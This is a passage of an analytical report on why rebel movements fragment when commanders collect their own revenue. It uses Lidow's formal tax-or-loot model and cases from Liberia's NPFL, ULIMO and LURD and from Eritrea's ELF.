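# Decentralized revenue and the fragmentation of armed movements into warlord factions

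## Leaders, commanders and who collects the money

An armed movement fragments when its field commanders stop obeying their leader, leave to found their own armed groups, or attack former comrades. In *Violent Order*, a 2016 book on Liberia's civil war that also compares rebel groups worldwide, Lidow found that more than 32% of rebel groups over three decades broke into factions at some point.

One explanation for why armed movements fragment is that a commander who runs his own mine, checkpoint or smuggling route needs his leader less than one who lives on what the leader gives him. Researchers disagree about whether this explains much of the fragmentation in civil wars, and much of the disagreement comes from using a few words loosely.

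### Three levels of command

*Feeding Civil War* (Lidow 2008), a paper based on fieldwork in Liberia and eastern Congo, simplifies a rebel group to three levels. A leader claims command over the whole movement. Several commanders serve under the leader, each controlling fighters and a territory on the leader's behalf. Soldiers serve under the commanders and man their checkpoints. Real movements also have deputies, staffs and political wings, but most of the trouble over money arises between leader and commander.

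A leader delegates because nobody can govern a large territory in person. In the early 1990s General Johnson T. Leamah of the National Patriotic Front of Liberia (NPFL), Charles Taylor's rebel movement, commanded nearly four thousand soldiers and several hundred square miles from the port town of Buchanan. According to Lidow, he planned operations, sent escorts with logging trucks, built a training base, organized a food tax and punished soldiers who misbehaved. Taylor visited often and without warning, and each time he gave Leamah $15,000 or more in cash.

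Delegation creates what economists call a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting a subordinate with different interests and private information to do what a superior wants. Factory owners face this problem too, but they can call the police when a manager steals, and workers can sue for unpaid wages. Rebel leaders and their commanders have no court to turn to. Leaders must rely on immediate cash payments, promises that commanders have some reason to believe, and punishment, which is risky when a commander has thousands of soldiers.

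### What a warlord is

Journalists call almost any man with a militia a warlord, and scholars do not agree on what the word means. Reno (1998), in *Warlord Politics and African States*, used it for a way of ruling, with Liberia, Sierra Leone, Zaire and Nigeria as cases. In Reno's account, political authority under warlord politics is almost impossible to tell from private business. The ruler, who can be a sitting president, uses wealth to gain loyalty and weapons, uses these to gather more wealth, and has no wish to build institutions that serve anyone else.

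Marten (2006), in *Warlordism in Comparative Perspective*, compared medieval Europe, Republican China, Somalia and Afghanistan and concluded that warlordism arises when armed men seize small pieces of territory in a disintegrating state for their own benefit, and hold them through charisma and patronage. Giustozzi (2005), in *The Debate on Warlordism*, drew on fieldwork in Afghanistan and emphasized the warlord's officers. Giustozzi defined a warlord as a politico-military actor outside the state who has military legitimacy, meaning that other fighting men accept him as their chief, but little or no political legitimacy. A tribal strongman who must consult the elders before mobilizing his militia falls outside this definition, regardless of the militia's size.

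Charles Taylor is a warlord under some of these definitions but not others. Giustozzi counts him among the warlords who won their wars, or nearly did. Freeman (2015), in *The African warlord revisited*, argues that Taylor was not a warlord while he sought the presidency, because a warlord wants the state to leave him alone and does not try to capture it. The phrase "small slices of territory" does not fit Taylor either, since in 1992 he claimed most of Liberia and parts of two neighbouring countries, according to Reno (1995) in *Reinvention of an African patrimonial state*.

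The accounts all describe a warlord as a commander who rules territory through a personal armed following and has no superior able to give him orders. That definition is enough for studying fragmentation. Under it, Taylor, who claimed command over the whole NPFL, was a leader, and the men under him were the potential warlords.

This definition rightly leaves out where the money comes from. Giustozzi objects to the assumption that warlords must live from crime or commerce, and points out that Japan and the Soviet Union often funded the warlords of Republican China. Also, if the definition required a private income, the claim that private incomes turn commanders into warlords would be true by definition and could not be tested.

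### Autonomy, splits, infighting and defection

Autonomy is a commander's ability in practice to ignore orders while nominally remaining in the movement. Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD) took up arms against Taylor's government after 1999. Its leaders forbade commanders to mine diamonds because they feared the stones would divide the movement, but Lidow found that members mined them anyway.

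A split occurs when part of a movement leaves to form a separate armed organization. In 1994 several high-ranking commanders left the United Liberation Movement of Liberia for Democracy (ULIMO), a rival of the NPFL in Liberia's first civil war, and set up their own faction. Infighting means armed clashes between factions of one movement, or between groups nominally on the same side. It can come before or after a split. In ULIMO it did both, starting before the commanders left and continuing between the two halves of the movement for the next year.

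Individual defection does not count as fragmentation in this report because it can shrink a movement without dividing it. A defector changes sides without founding a new group, as militiamen did in Georgia after the Soviet collapse when they joined rival militias. The same shortage of money among leaders may also cause defection.

A researcher who counts armed groups will notice when a group splits, but not when commanders start acting on their own within it. LURD would count as a single group throughout. Yet when its forces took the Freeport outside Monrovia in August 2003, with stores that could have financed the movement for a long time, commanders and soldiers looted the port and sold the goods on their own account. The leadership saw little of the profit. If income in commanders' hands leads mostly to this kind of disobedience, and only sometimes to a formal break, studies of splits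 will understate its effect.

### Who receives the money first

Leader-held revenue is money that goes first to the leader, who then passes it down. Commander-held revenue is money that a commander collects first, and any share he pays the leader is a remittance. Lidow's 2008 paper calls these "top-down" and "bottom-up" resources. Top-down resources include contracts with foreign companies, funds from foreign governments and anything else that accrues directly to the leader. Bottom-up resources include loot, easily exploited natural resources, some farm produce and most forms of taxation.

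In nearly every movement, the leader controls some of the revenue and the commanders control some. Lidow proposed to classify movements by the percentage of total revenue that the leader controls directly. NPFL commanders kept whatever they raised in their districts, including a large part of the daily fee of about ten US cents that market sellers paid, and Taylor never expected them to send him any of it. Lidow still treats the NPFL as a top-down organization because Taylor was receiving an estimated $100 million a year from foreign firms, which he could use to reward commanders or withhold from those who disobeyed. Lidow's formal model of why commanders obey builds on this ability to withhold money.

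Foreign support does not always give a leader money. Guinea gave LURD weapons but, as far as Lidow could establish, no cash, which its leader needed to pay and feed soldiers. LURD therefore had to live off each town it captured, and any commander who found something valuable there had reason to sell it before a superior claimed it.

Who collects the income from a good is a separate question from how easily people can loot it. *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (Snyder 2004) defines lootable wealth as high-value goods with low economic barriers to entry. The standard example is alluvial diamonds, which lie in river gravel. A miner can extract them with a pick, a shovel and a sieve, and can hide a stone by swallowing it. Snyder's cases show that who ends up with the income can vary while the good stays the same. Sierra Leone had diamonds in its rivers throughout a stable regime from 1968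 to 1990 and a civil war from 1991 to 2002. Snyder argues that rulers can sometimes force or tempt private miners into sharing the proceeds, and that order suffers when such arrangements break down.

Snyder was writing about governments and private miners, but the reasoning also applies to leaders and commanders. Lootable goods tend to end up in commanders' hands because they are hard to monopolize and easy to hide. However, a leader may keep control of a diamond field by supervising the digging closely, and a commander may live well on market fees, which involve no lootable good.

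Lidow's vocabulary changed between the 2008 paper, which uses the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up", and the 2016 book. In *Conclusion*, the book's final chapter, Lidow (2016) uses "lootable resources" for revenues that commanders or other subordinates collect. In that sense, the market fees an NPFL commander collects are lootable and a diamond field the leader supervises directly is not, which is the reverse of Snyder's usage. Lidow's finding that lootable resources are associated with a higher risk of factional breaks is therefore about who collects the revenue. It would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about gems, although alluvial diamonds are also Lidow's favourite illustration.

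### Four hard cases

When soldiers collect a toll at a roadblock and the money ends up in a central account, who holds the revenue depends on whose employee takes the cash. If the leader's treasury has its own clerk at the barrier, the toll is leader-held, even if the barrier is in a commander's district. If the commander's men take the fees and he forwards them, the revenue is commander-held and the payment is a remittance. This is true even if he forwards every cent for years, because he can stop doing so.

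The Congrès National pour la Défense du Peuple (CNDP), a mainly Tutsi movement that Laurent Nkunda led in eastern Congo, had some of both. In 2007 its men charged minibuses $10 and lorries $25 or $100, and gave truck drivers receipts for "security" fees. Local commanders collected taxes in their areas, but they also applied to headquarters for supplies and funds, from which Lidow infers that Nkunda had substantial money of his own. Part of it came from import and export duties at the Bunagana border crossing. Lidow counts these as top-down because a leader can oversee a single post. The road fees are harder to place. Receipts help a leader to check what a commander has taken, but they do not put the money in the leader's hands. (The coltan levies of M23, a later movement in the same province, raise the same difficulty.)

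Commanders may find it hard to capture the revenue from a foreign mining contract that the leader has signed. Reno reported that members of an international iron-ore consortium allegedly paid Taylor $10 million a month in return for ore and cooperation. Iron ore is worth little without a railway, a port and a buyer, so a commander who seized the mine would gain little. But he controls the road or track that the firm depends on, and if the firm starts paying him for safe passage, that part of its spending becomes commander-held revenue, regardless of the contract.

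In Lidow's scheme, kimberlite diamonds, which lie in solid rock and require heavy machinery, yield top-down revenue. Alluvial diamonds usually yield bottom-up revenue, because no leader can supervise a large number of scattered diggings. But if a movement holds only one alluvial field, its leader can oversee the digging directly, and Lidow classifies the revenue as top-down. The classification can therefore change during a war, when a movement captures more fields or its leader moves away from the first one. Coding movements only by the resources in their territory would miss these changes.

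Ransom is commander-held when a commander's men seize a traveller and the family pays the commander's go-between, but leader-held when a foreign company pays into an account that the leader controls, even if the same commander guards the prisoner. That commander still has more leverage than one beside an iron mine, because he can refuse to release the captive until he gets his share. Locally negotiated ransoms will therefore mostly be commander-held, unless the leader can take custody of the hostages.

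### The claim and its rivals

The hypothesis is that the larger the share of a movement's revenue that reaches commanders before the leader, the more likely the movement is to fragment. Fragmentation here includes commanders acting autonomously, splits and infighting.

Social ties are the closest rival explanation. Family connections and a shared past make a leader's promises believable, and Leamah joined the NPFL after learning that he was related to Taylor's wife. Training can have a similar effect through socialization, the process by which shared experience makes members follow group norms without payment or threat. CNDP recruits trained for nine months before the fighting began and for about three months afterwards, while the NPFL gave its first recruits three weeks of training and later ones none. Reno (2002), in *Armed Rebellion in Collapsed States*, also observed that many warlords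 in Somalia, Liberia and Congo had held high office and built up commercial connections before they took up arms. Such a leader brings both followers and income into the movement, so it is hard to say which makes him independent.

Another explanation involves patrons, the outside governments, companies or diasporas that supply money, arms or troops. Lidow found that about 75% of the seventy-three rebel groups strong enough to hold territory between 1980 and 2003 depended on a patron for money or military equipment. Some patrons prefer a weak leader they can steer, so they withhold cash. In those cases, the patron may have caused both the empty treasury and the divisions within the movement.

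Winning or losing battles could affect a commander's loyalty regardless of income, since defeat makes staying in the movement less valuable and victory makes it more valuable. Lidow's model leaves out competition with government forces, so evidence for this must come from elsewhere. Finally, peace talks offer government posts, and there are seldom enough for everyone. The fighting inside ULIMO in 1994 began over the allocation of positions in a transitional government. But Thomas Karla, one of the commanders who broke away, also had his base in the diamond fields, distrusted the movement's leader, Alhaji Kromah, and received no money from him. ULIMO's split is therefore consistent with at least three of the explanations, and is not enough on its own to choose between them.

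## Why a commander with his own income stops obeying

Money, ethnicity and a quarrel over government posts could each explain ULIMO's split, so the argument about money is useful only if it predicts something the other two explanations do not. Finding such a prediction requires a closer account of what a commander considers when deciding whether to obey an order.

### Obedience without contracts

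*Recruitment and Allegiance* (Gates 2002) applied the principal–agent problem to rebel armies when theorists of civil war wrote mostly about the state. In Gates's model, geography, ethnicity and ideology affect how well a movement fights, whom it can recruit and whether its members stay loyal. *Recruitment, Retention, and Religion in Rebel Groups* (Gates and Nordås 2014) restated the model and adapted it to religious movements.

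The model's participation constraint is that belonging to the movement must be worth at least as much to a member as the best life he could have outside it. Its compatibility constraint is that obeying must be worth at least as much to him as anything else he could do while remaining a member. When a movement recruits at gunpoint, the threat makes the alternative to joining worthless, so almost any treatment satisfies the participation constraint, but the recruit still has no reason to obey when no officer is watching. A commander with his own mine is mainly a problem of the compatibility constraint, because he is content to belong but would rather mine than fight.

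Gates and Nordås use "defection" to mean any act other than the assigned task, not only changing sides. In their account, the value of disobeying is what a fighter gains before anyone notices, plus what he can expect afterwards, when the leader may or may not manage to punish him. Punishment is less likely the further he is from the leader socially or ideologically, and supervision is easier when he is physically close. The rewards for obeying can include comradeship or the sense of serving God, which for some fighters outweigh any wage.

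A commander discounts promises of payment heavily and values cash in hand, because no court will enforce the promises. Lidow (2016), in *Leaders, Commanders, and Soldiers*, calls such cash "spot payments", which must exceed what the commander could get on his own and must come from money he cannot reach. Market taxes and alluvial diamonds do not meet the second condition, since the leader would have to ask commanders for the money to pay them. Lidow concludes that the funds almost always come from partners outside the movement. He credits Gates with the basic analysis and adds two factors to it, the commander's hope of rewards after the war and a patron who decides how much money the leader has.

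### To tax or to loot

In the 2008 paper, Lidow expresses the argument as a small formal model. A commander holds a district containing productive wealth V, such as herds, grain stores and traders' stock. Each round, he chooses to tax or loot. If he taxes, he takes a modest share t of the wealth, the district stays as productive as before, and the leader pays him a salary S. If he loots, he takes a larger share a, receives no salary, and leaves only (1 − a)V for the next round. The leader wants him to tax, because working markets feed the soldiers and make the movement look like a government. The model initially assumes that the leader sees everything and always pays what is due.

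To illustrate Lidow's model with numbers, suppose a district is worth V = 100, the tax share is t = 0.1 and the looting share is a = 0.5. In a single round, the commander gets 10 plus his salary if he taxes the district and 50 if he loots it. He therefore obeys only if his salary is at least 40, or (a − t)V in general.

A commander who expects to keep his district has more to think about, since looting now leaves less for later. Let d be the weight he puts on the next round compared with this one, so that at d = 0.5 a payment of 100 next round is worth 50 to him today. If he taxes for ever, his income is worth

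(tV + S) / (1 − d)

and if he loots for ever, it is worth

aV / (1 − d(1 − a)).

The second formula has the extra (1 − a) because each haul is smaller than the last. At d = 0.5, looting forever is worth about 67, and taxing forever is worth 20 plus twice the salary. A salary of about 23 is now enough to make taxing worth as much as looting, compared with 40 in the single round.

That figure holds only if a commander who loots never draws pay again. Many leaders could not cut him off for good, because they have nobody to put in his place. If pay instead resumes as soon as he behaves, he can loot once for 50 and then tax the damaged district, which is worth 55 plus one salary in all. To beat this, the leader must pay 35, which is 50% more than if he could dismiss the commander.

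If a commander is patient enough, with d at about 0.89 or higher, he does better by living off a healthy district than by stripping it, even if the leader pays him nothing. This is the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who expects to stay will tax rather than plunder. But few commanders in a civil war can be that patient, because they may die, lose the leader's favour or be transferred to another front. Lidow therefore expects them to have shorter horizons than their leaders.

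Expecting the war to end has the same effect as impatience. If the commander knows which round will be the last, he has no future income to protect in that round, so he loots unless his salary covers the full 40 he would gain from one round of looting. On a salary of 10, he starts looting two rounds before the end, even if he values later income as highly as present income. A commander can therefore obey for years and then start looting when he hears that negotiators have set a date for the war to end.

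The commander's own income enters the model through V. If miners find diamonds and the district becomes worth ten times as much, the salary needed to keep him from looting also rises tenfold, but the leader's treasury has not grown. The required salary also depends on what the leader orders. If the leader demands half of the commander's tax revenue, the commander's share falls to 0.05, the one-round salary rises to 45, and he will tax without pay only if d is at least about 0.95. A complete ban on mining is even harder to enforce because it leaves him no lawful income from the diamonds. He then gains nothing by preserving them, so he will not obey without pay, however patient he is.

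In the model, the salary needed to keep a commander obedient rises with the gap between what he can take and what he is allowed to keep. Raising his permitted share of taxes from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the one-round salary from 40 to 20. The hypothesis that commander-held revenue causes fragmentation is therefore too simple. A leader who lets commanders keep their local revenue could be buying their loyalty, provided that disobedience is not much more lucrative.

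### What the leader does not see

So far the leader has noticed every act of looting. Now suppose that he misses looting with probability p, and that he still pays the commander's salary, S, when he misses it. In a single round, looting brings the commander 50 + pS on average, and taxing still brings 10 + S. The salary needed to deter looting becomes 40/(1 − p). This is 80 if the leader misses half of the looting, 160 if he misses three quarters, and 400, or four times the wealth of the district, if he misses nine tenths.

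In a single round, a large enough salary would deter a commander from looting as long as there is any chance of detection. But no leader has unlimited money, and for any salary a leader can afford, there is a level of p above which the commander loots. So Lidow's conclusion that looting is the better choice above some value of p, whatever the salary, holds in practice, though it is stronger than the algebra supports.

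Leaders see less of remote villages than of large towns, and after a battle they can seldom tell which unit looted a shop. This part of the model therefore predicts that looting will be worst in remote villages and after battles, even in a movement whose leader is rich. The same reasoning applies to a commander and his soldiers at a distant roadblock.

### When the leader needs the district's money

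A leader with no money of his own must pay the commander's salary out of the commander's district. He then becomes a second person who can tax or loot the same wealth, and his promises lose their value.

Suppose the leader tells the commander to tax lightly and promises to leave the rest alone. The more lightly the commander taxes, the more wealth remains in the district for the leader to seize. If the leader takes half of that wealth every round, a commander who taxes collects 10, then 5, then 2.5, and never more than 20 in total, even if he is perfectly patient. If he loots at once, he gets 50. Patience therefore no longer makes salaries unnecessary, as it did in the simpler case.

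Neither man needs to be especially greedy for this to happen. In the last round, both do best by looting. Each knows the other will loot then, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both loot from the start, although both would have earned more by taxing. Lidow compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players could let a pot of money grow but reason backwards from the end and take it immediately.

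A leader can keep his commander from looting if he values order for reasons other than money, perhaps because he hopes to become president or feels bound to the people of the district. But the commander must believe this and expect to keep the district long enough to benefit. Lidow doubts that many leaders are convincing. Even a leader who sincerely wants to govern well may need ammunition this month, and a commander who knows this has reason to take the cattle before the leader asks for them. Soldiers face the same choice at their checkpoints, so the arrangement can fail there too. Lidow excludes movements with exceptionally strong ethnic or ideological bonds, whose members may hold back without being paid to.

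### Why punishment weakens

A leader with an empty treasury might try harsher discipline, but a commander can go home if the penalties are too severe. If civilian life is worth 20 to the commander, and he expects 100 from a district and a salary of 40 at d = 0.5, the leader can impose penalties worth almost 80 before he would rather leave. A looting commander's prospects are worth about 67 at first, but they fall to 33 after one round and 17 after two, as the district empties. By then he would be no worse off as a civilian, and the leader can threaten him only with violence. Lidow adds that a commander may loot heavily in the early rounds so that he has less to lose later.

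The theory in the 2008 paper allows for only one way of leaving, a return to civilian life, which appears in the discussion of punishment and is not a move in the game. A commander in the model can tax or loot, but he cannot take his fighters away to found a new movement, accept money from the government, or attack a neighboring commander. However long he loots, he remains a member of the movement. The model therefore explains disobedience and looting, which are forms of autonomy, but does not explain when autonomy becomes a split. Lidow later connected leaders' finances with splits by comparing many rebel groups, but that link does not follow from the tax-or-loot game.

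The 2008 paper was also meant to explain why food markets worked in some rebel territories and collapsed in others. Its evidence from Liberia covers how commanders and soldiers treated traders. Their treatment of traders is a reasonable measure of obedience where the leader wanted markets open, but a poor measure of a movement's unity.

### The NPFL: paying for order

Charles Taylor had what a leader needs in the model. He paid many of his commanders irregularly, giving them what they called tokens on holidays, after successful operations or for running a district well. According to Lidow, this kept them busy trying to impress him. When Taylor heard that commanders were looting or had lost control of their men, he jailed them or sent them to the front, where there was little left to tax. He delivered General Leamah's salary in person, $15,000 or more at a time, and because he came without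 warning, he was also more likely to discover misconduct.

Commanders also had reason to believe in rewards after the war. Leamah died before Taylor won the presidency in 1997, but Taylor made his successor, Roland Duo, head of security at a large timber company. (Leamah's portrait needs some caution, as does that of the ULIMO commander Thomas Karla. To protect informants, Lidow based both on commanders who had died in the war, and describes their experiences as similar to those of other senior men. They are illustrations, and nobody can check them as biographies. The research behind them was extensive, with fourteen months of fieldwork and interviews with nearly all the surviving leaders and top commanders.)

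The model explains where looting happened inside NPFL territory better than it explains how much there was overall. In most towns, people traded in open markets, soldiers usually paid for what they took, and residents could complain to the commander, who often punished the offender severely. On the roads outside, soldiers at checkpoints robbed traders and beat those who resisted. Commanders fed the soldiers in town but not those at remote roadblocks, who rarely faced punishment. Lidow argues that Taylor judged a commander by the town he visited, so commanders gained nothing by feeding and supervising men Taylor would never see.

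About a year into the war, the NPFL introduced passes. A trader who registered with the local commander could cross roadblocks for a small cash payment. Some women traders gained similar passage through relationships with soldiers and commanders, and became known as soldiers' wives. In both cases, a superior was likely to hear about a robbery, and these travellers crossed more safely. Nothing else about the roads had changed, so this is fairly good evidence that the risk of being reported deterred soldiers from robbing travellers.

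Gerdes's *Civil War and State Formation* (2013) describes a similar geographic pattern, based on different research. Order was best near Taylor's headquarters at Gbarnga. In the outlying counties, communications were poor and the generals ran what a 1992 press report called a fiefdom system. Gerdes also attributes the contrast to social ties. Many fighters in the core territory came from the same communities as the villagers and felt bound by the same customs. Fighters farther from Gbarnga tended to have weaker ties to the villagers as well as less supervision, and the Liberian evidence cannot fully separate the two effects.

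Gerdes also argues that outsiders have often overestimated the NPFL's income. Reno reported iron-ore payments of $10 million a month, but later research that Gerdes cites found a royalty of $10,000 a month. Reno's figure is hard to believe, since estimates put the country's entire iron-ore exports at $40 million in 1990 and less in the following years. Lidow's figure of $100 million a year from foreign firms may therefore be much too high. A lower income weakens the argument less than it might seem, because giving twenty commanders $15,000 each on monthly visits would have cost $3.6 million a year. Taylor could have paid that from timber alone if even the modest estimates of his timber trade are of the right order of magnitude.

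The NPFL's splits fit the hypothesis less well. *Inside the NPFL* (Lidow 2016) reports that the movement broke into competing factions twice, both times when Taylor's ability to offer incentives had faltered. A break in 1994 fits that timing. West African peacekeepers had captured the port of Buchanan early in 1993 and ended the ore exports, and in 1994 three senior NPFL executives led away an estimated 3,000 fighters. Yet Gerdes attributes the size of this following to the connections the three had built within the movement, and does not mention local revenue. The NPFL also suffered severe defeats in 1994, so commanders had reasons besides pay to doubt Taylor's future. Looting became widespread in the core territory only after the defeats and the break, so it was at least partly a result of them.

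Another betrayal that year suggests that the model should also account for bribes from enemies. General Cassius Jacobs, who held one of Taylor's most trusted posts, was in charge of defending Gbarnga, but he took a bribe from the peacekeepers and let the town fall. A leader has to pay a commander more than he can earn from his district and more than an enemy will pay him to give it up.

### ULIMO: diamonds and two government seats

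ULIMO did not pay its commanders a salary. Karla, one of those commanders, had started out in a self-defence group in Sierra Leone's refugee camps that grew into the insurgency. He put up with Alhaji Kromah as leader because Kromah seemed to offer the only chance of getting weapons. Kromah found little outside support, and Karla struggled to supply his men with food and ammunition at his base in the diamond fields. At first Karla ran training camps and organized food distribution, but he later gave up both, and he and his troops turned to mining diamonds and robbing civilians. Lidow argues that Karla changed because he no longer believed Kromah would reward him after the war.

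The order of events is useful evidence for the model. The diamonds were already there when Karla was still running training camps, so their presence alone cannot explain why he stopped. He stopped when he lowered his estimate of what Kromah would ever pay him, which is when the model predicts that a commander will start looting. However, this evidence all comes from one portrait of a man who could not be interviewed.

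The split itself had a political trigger. According to UCDP's *ULIMO*, an entry in Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, a peace agreement gave the movement two seats in a transitional government, and Kromah's appointees took both. Kromah was a Mandingo and his field commander, Roosevelt Johnson, was a Krahn, and many in the ranks were unsure which of them led the movement. In March 1994 their followers began fighting in the streets, Krahn against Mandingo, and by June there were two organizations. UCDP dates the actual division to some time in 1993, before the fighting began. Human Rights Watch also reported in 1994 that the movement had divided along ethnic lines.

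Neither account mentions diamonds. Money may still have made the break possible, because a commander with a diamond field can feed his men without Kromah's help. The two seats may then have affected only its timing. Testing this would require knowing how individual commanders chose. If Krahn commanders without mines stayed with Kromah while those with mines left, income mattered. If Krahn and Mandingo fighters followed their own ethnic group regardless of who held the mines, income explains the looting before 1994 but little about the split. The published accounts support ethnicity more than income as the explanation, though they were not written to answer this question.

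### LURD: the same town ten years later

Two rebel movements held Madina a decade apart, and residents described life under both to Lidow in 2007. In 1992, under the NPFL, the town had a busy market. Its chief gave food to the local commander, who distributed it to his soldiers. People could travel, though soldiers often robbed them on the roads. By late 2002, under LURD, soldiers had systematically looted the town and were forcing residents to carry heavy loads to the Sierra Leonean border. Residents lived on what they could find in the forest. Conditions did not improve in the nearly two years that LURD held Madina, so the disorder was more than the aftermath of a battle.

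The comparison holds location constant, which most studies of civil war cannot do. LURD controlled much of the land that Taylor had held, including timber, diamonds and rubber plantations, but it lacked a leader with cash. Members had chosen Sekou Conneh, a former car salesman, mainly because his wife was spiritual adviser to the president of Guinea, whose government armed the movement.

LURD's leaders tried to impose order, so their troops' behaviour does not simply reflect what the leaders wanted. In mid-2001 the leaders began political education for soldiers, set up forums for civilian complaints, and executed at least one soldier for killing a civilian. Abuses in Lofa County largely stopped, but they were common again by the end of the year. The leaders also copied the NPFL's passes, which allowed civilians to travel, but soldiers still took any valuables from travellers who had no personal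 connection to the movement. The passes had worked for Taylor but failed for Conneh, presumably because reporting a theft to a superior achieves little when the superior is also stealing and cannot pay soldiers to be honest.

Conneh also competed directly with his commanders for revenue. When LURD captured a town, the leadership took car engines and other expensive goods to the border to exchange for weapons, so commanders and their soldiers hurried to sell whatever they found. This fits the game in which leader and commander draw on the same district. Members also ignored the leaders' ban on diamond mining, which fits the case in which a commander gains nothing by obeying unless somebody pays him.

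Lidow considers other explanations for the difference between the two movements. A long time horizon is not enough, because LURD held some towns for much longer than the NPFL had and still did not protect their markets. The quality of the recruits does not explain the difference either, since Lidow regards both movements as full of opportunists. Lidow cannot rule out local ties. Early in the war, the NPFL had recruited community leaders who could report and restrain misconduct, whereas many communities saw LURD as a force of outsiders. However, Lidow objects that NPFL towns kept their markets after those leaders had withdrawn their support.

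LURD looted as the model predicts, but it stayed more united than the broader hypothesis would suggest. Its founders had kept out ULIMO's former top leaders because they thought them too divisive, and the coalition held together long enough to drive Taylor from power in 2003. Taylor's own movement had split twice, even though its leader controlled far more revenue. LURD's commanders depended on Conneh for almost nothing except Guinean weapons, and when they reached the Freeport, they emptied it for their own profit while still fighting under his name.

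## When a commander leaves and when he only stops paying

Sekou Conneh could do little to stop LURD's commanders from keeping their loot, so they had no need to leave. In a weak movement, a commander can usually keep his money and stay. If he leaves anyway, something else must have made staying worse for him than leaving.

### What membership is worth

The inequality below is this report's own simplification and does not come from the research literature. Suppose a commander collects an income R each year and owes his leader a share r of it. In return he receives benefits worth B, such as ammunition, reinforcements and a believable promise of office after the war. If he left, he would keep all of R, but he would lose B and bear an extra cost K, because he would face the government, and perhaps his former comrades, alone. Staying is worth (1 − r)R + B to him, and leaving is worth R − K. He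 therefore stays if

B + K ≥ rR.

If B = 20 and K = 25, membership is worth 45 to the commander. With R = 100 and r = 0.3, he owes 30, so he stays. If traders then switch to his road and R rises to 300, he owes 90 and does better by leaving. The leader can prevent this by halving the share to 0.15. The commander then owes 45, which equals the value of membership, and the leader receives 45 instead of the original 30.

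The leader can never collect more than B + K from a commander, however rich the commander becomes. At an income of 900, the commander will pay at most 5%. Local wealth therefore does not force a split as long as the leader accepts a shrinking share. The movement can survive as a loose federation in which commanders tax and govern their own districts under one flag and send the leader little or nothing.

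A commander may also stop paying without leaving. If the leader tolerates this, the commander keeps both R and B, which is better than leaving whenever B + K is above zero. A split therefore depends on the leader as much as on the commander. If the leader responds by cutting off supplies and sending troops, the commander already bears most of the cost of leaving and may as well leave.

Leaders sometimes have good reason to be strict. Suppose that nine other commanders each earn 100 and pay 30. If the leader makes a private deal with the rich commander, he collects 270 from the nine and 45 from the rich commander. But if the nine hear of the deal and insist on the same rate, they pay 15 each and his total falls to 180. He would collect 270 if he let the rich commander go and kept the nine at the old rate, although he would lose that commander's fighters. A leader can also misjudge how much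 a commander still needs him, which is harder to observe than traffic at a checkpoint.

### A federation in Eritrea

The Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF), which took up arms for independence from Ethiopia in 1961, deliberately created a federation of this kind. *The Eritrean Liberation Front* (Tedla, 2014) describes how the group's exiled leaders, copying the Algerian revolution, divided the country into four military zones in 1965 and added a fifth in 1966. They chose each zone's commander from the area, recruited most of the fighters locally, and left each zone to support itself by taxing residents and businesses. The leaders got their own money and arms from Arab governments, especially Syria's, and seem to have asked the zones for little or no money.

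Within two or three years, the zone commanders were stronger than the office in Kassala, Sudan, that was supposed to supervise them. One commander burned villages over what he saw as a matter of tribal honour, and another gave the key posts in his zone to his own ethnic group. The Kassala office knew about the favouritism but could not stop it. At a conference in October 1966, Zone Four reported that it had asked the neighbouring zones for help against an Ethiopian attack but received none. Zones One and Two were quarrelling over their boundary, but all the zones still belonged to the ELF.

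Local taxes explain only part of this independence. Drought made taxes and donations hard to collect in 1966, and Zone Four raised just 500 units of local currency that year, but the commanders did not become more obedient. They also had support from three of the exiled leaders, each of whom had adopted a zone with shared ethnic or regional ties and supplied it with weapons, information and places on training courses abroad. Because these leaders were competing with one another, their support strengthened commanders against the movement's central office. Revenue controlled by leaders can hold a movement together only if those leaders are united.

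Federation also weakens a movement militarily. Sinno, in *Armed groups' organizational structure and their strategic options*, argues that only centralized organizations can use sophisticated strategies that depend on dividing their opponents. The ELF could not even manage a joint defence against Ethiopia's large offensive of March 1967. Ethiopian troops scattered the weak fifth zone in the highlands, then swept west through Zone One and into Zone Two. A leader who lowers r to avoid a split may keep the movement nominally united but lose the ability to direct a campaign.

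### What raises or lowers the cost of leaving

The supply of arms has the most direct effect on B. Lidow points out that large offensives require regular shipments of ammunition, which rebels must get from a foreign government or buy from arms dealers. When a patron delivers only to the leader, even a commander with a gold mine depends on him. But a commander who can buy ammunition across a border needs the leader much less. If B falls from 20 to 5 for this reason, the most the leader can collect falls from 45 to 30. Local income therefore affects the decision both by increasing what the commander owes and by paying for substitutes for what the leader provides.

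The leader's ability to punish raises K, as long as the punishment falls on those who leave. Lidow warns that a leader who tries to punish his troops could provoke a factional break or mass defection. The ELF's Zone Five, which contained most of its Christian fighters, shows how this can happen. In September 1967, 21 fighters from the zone went over to Ethiopia. According to the zone's commander, Welday Kahsai, his deputy blamed the rest of the unit and executed 38 of them. Kahsai was in Khartoum for medical treatment at the time. In November he and 19 fighters surrendered at the Ethiopian embassy there.

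Kahsai had very little money to protect. Zone Five covered the province around Asmara, Eritrea's richest city, but Tedla reports that the Kassala office kept the city's contributions for itself and left the zone dependent on the others. What changed was the danger of staying. Ethiopia had also announced an amnesty that summer, so leaving had become safer. In the inequality, B + K had fallen below zero, and a leader cannot keep a commander in that position even by asking him for nothing. (Kahsai's departure was a defection and not a split.)

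A government can therefore raise or lower K. If it attacks every rebel it finds, a breakaway commander loses his allies and gains no safety. If it offers him an amnesty, a salary or weapons to use against his former leader, K may become negative.

K also depends on how many of a commander's men would follow him. The ELF recruited fighters in their home areas because its leaders expected residents to cooperate more readily with people they knew. This also gave each commander a force with stronger ties to him and his district than to the exiles in Cairo. A commander with local income can strengthen such ties by paying his soldiers himself. But if they joined for the cause, or share the leader's ethnicity and not his, they may stay with the movement even if he takes his mine out of it.

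Rewards after victory are part of B, discounted for the risk that they never come. Suppose a ministry is worth 100 to the commander, the movement has an even chance of winning, and he thinks the leader is 40% likely to keep his word. The promise is then worth 20. If he comes to distrust the leader and lowers that estimate to 10%, it is worth 5. Peace talks can change its value even more abruptly, because they turn vague promises to everyone into a short list of posts, as they did in ULIMO.

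### Splits, coups and the balance of power

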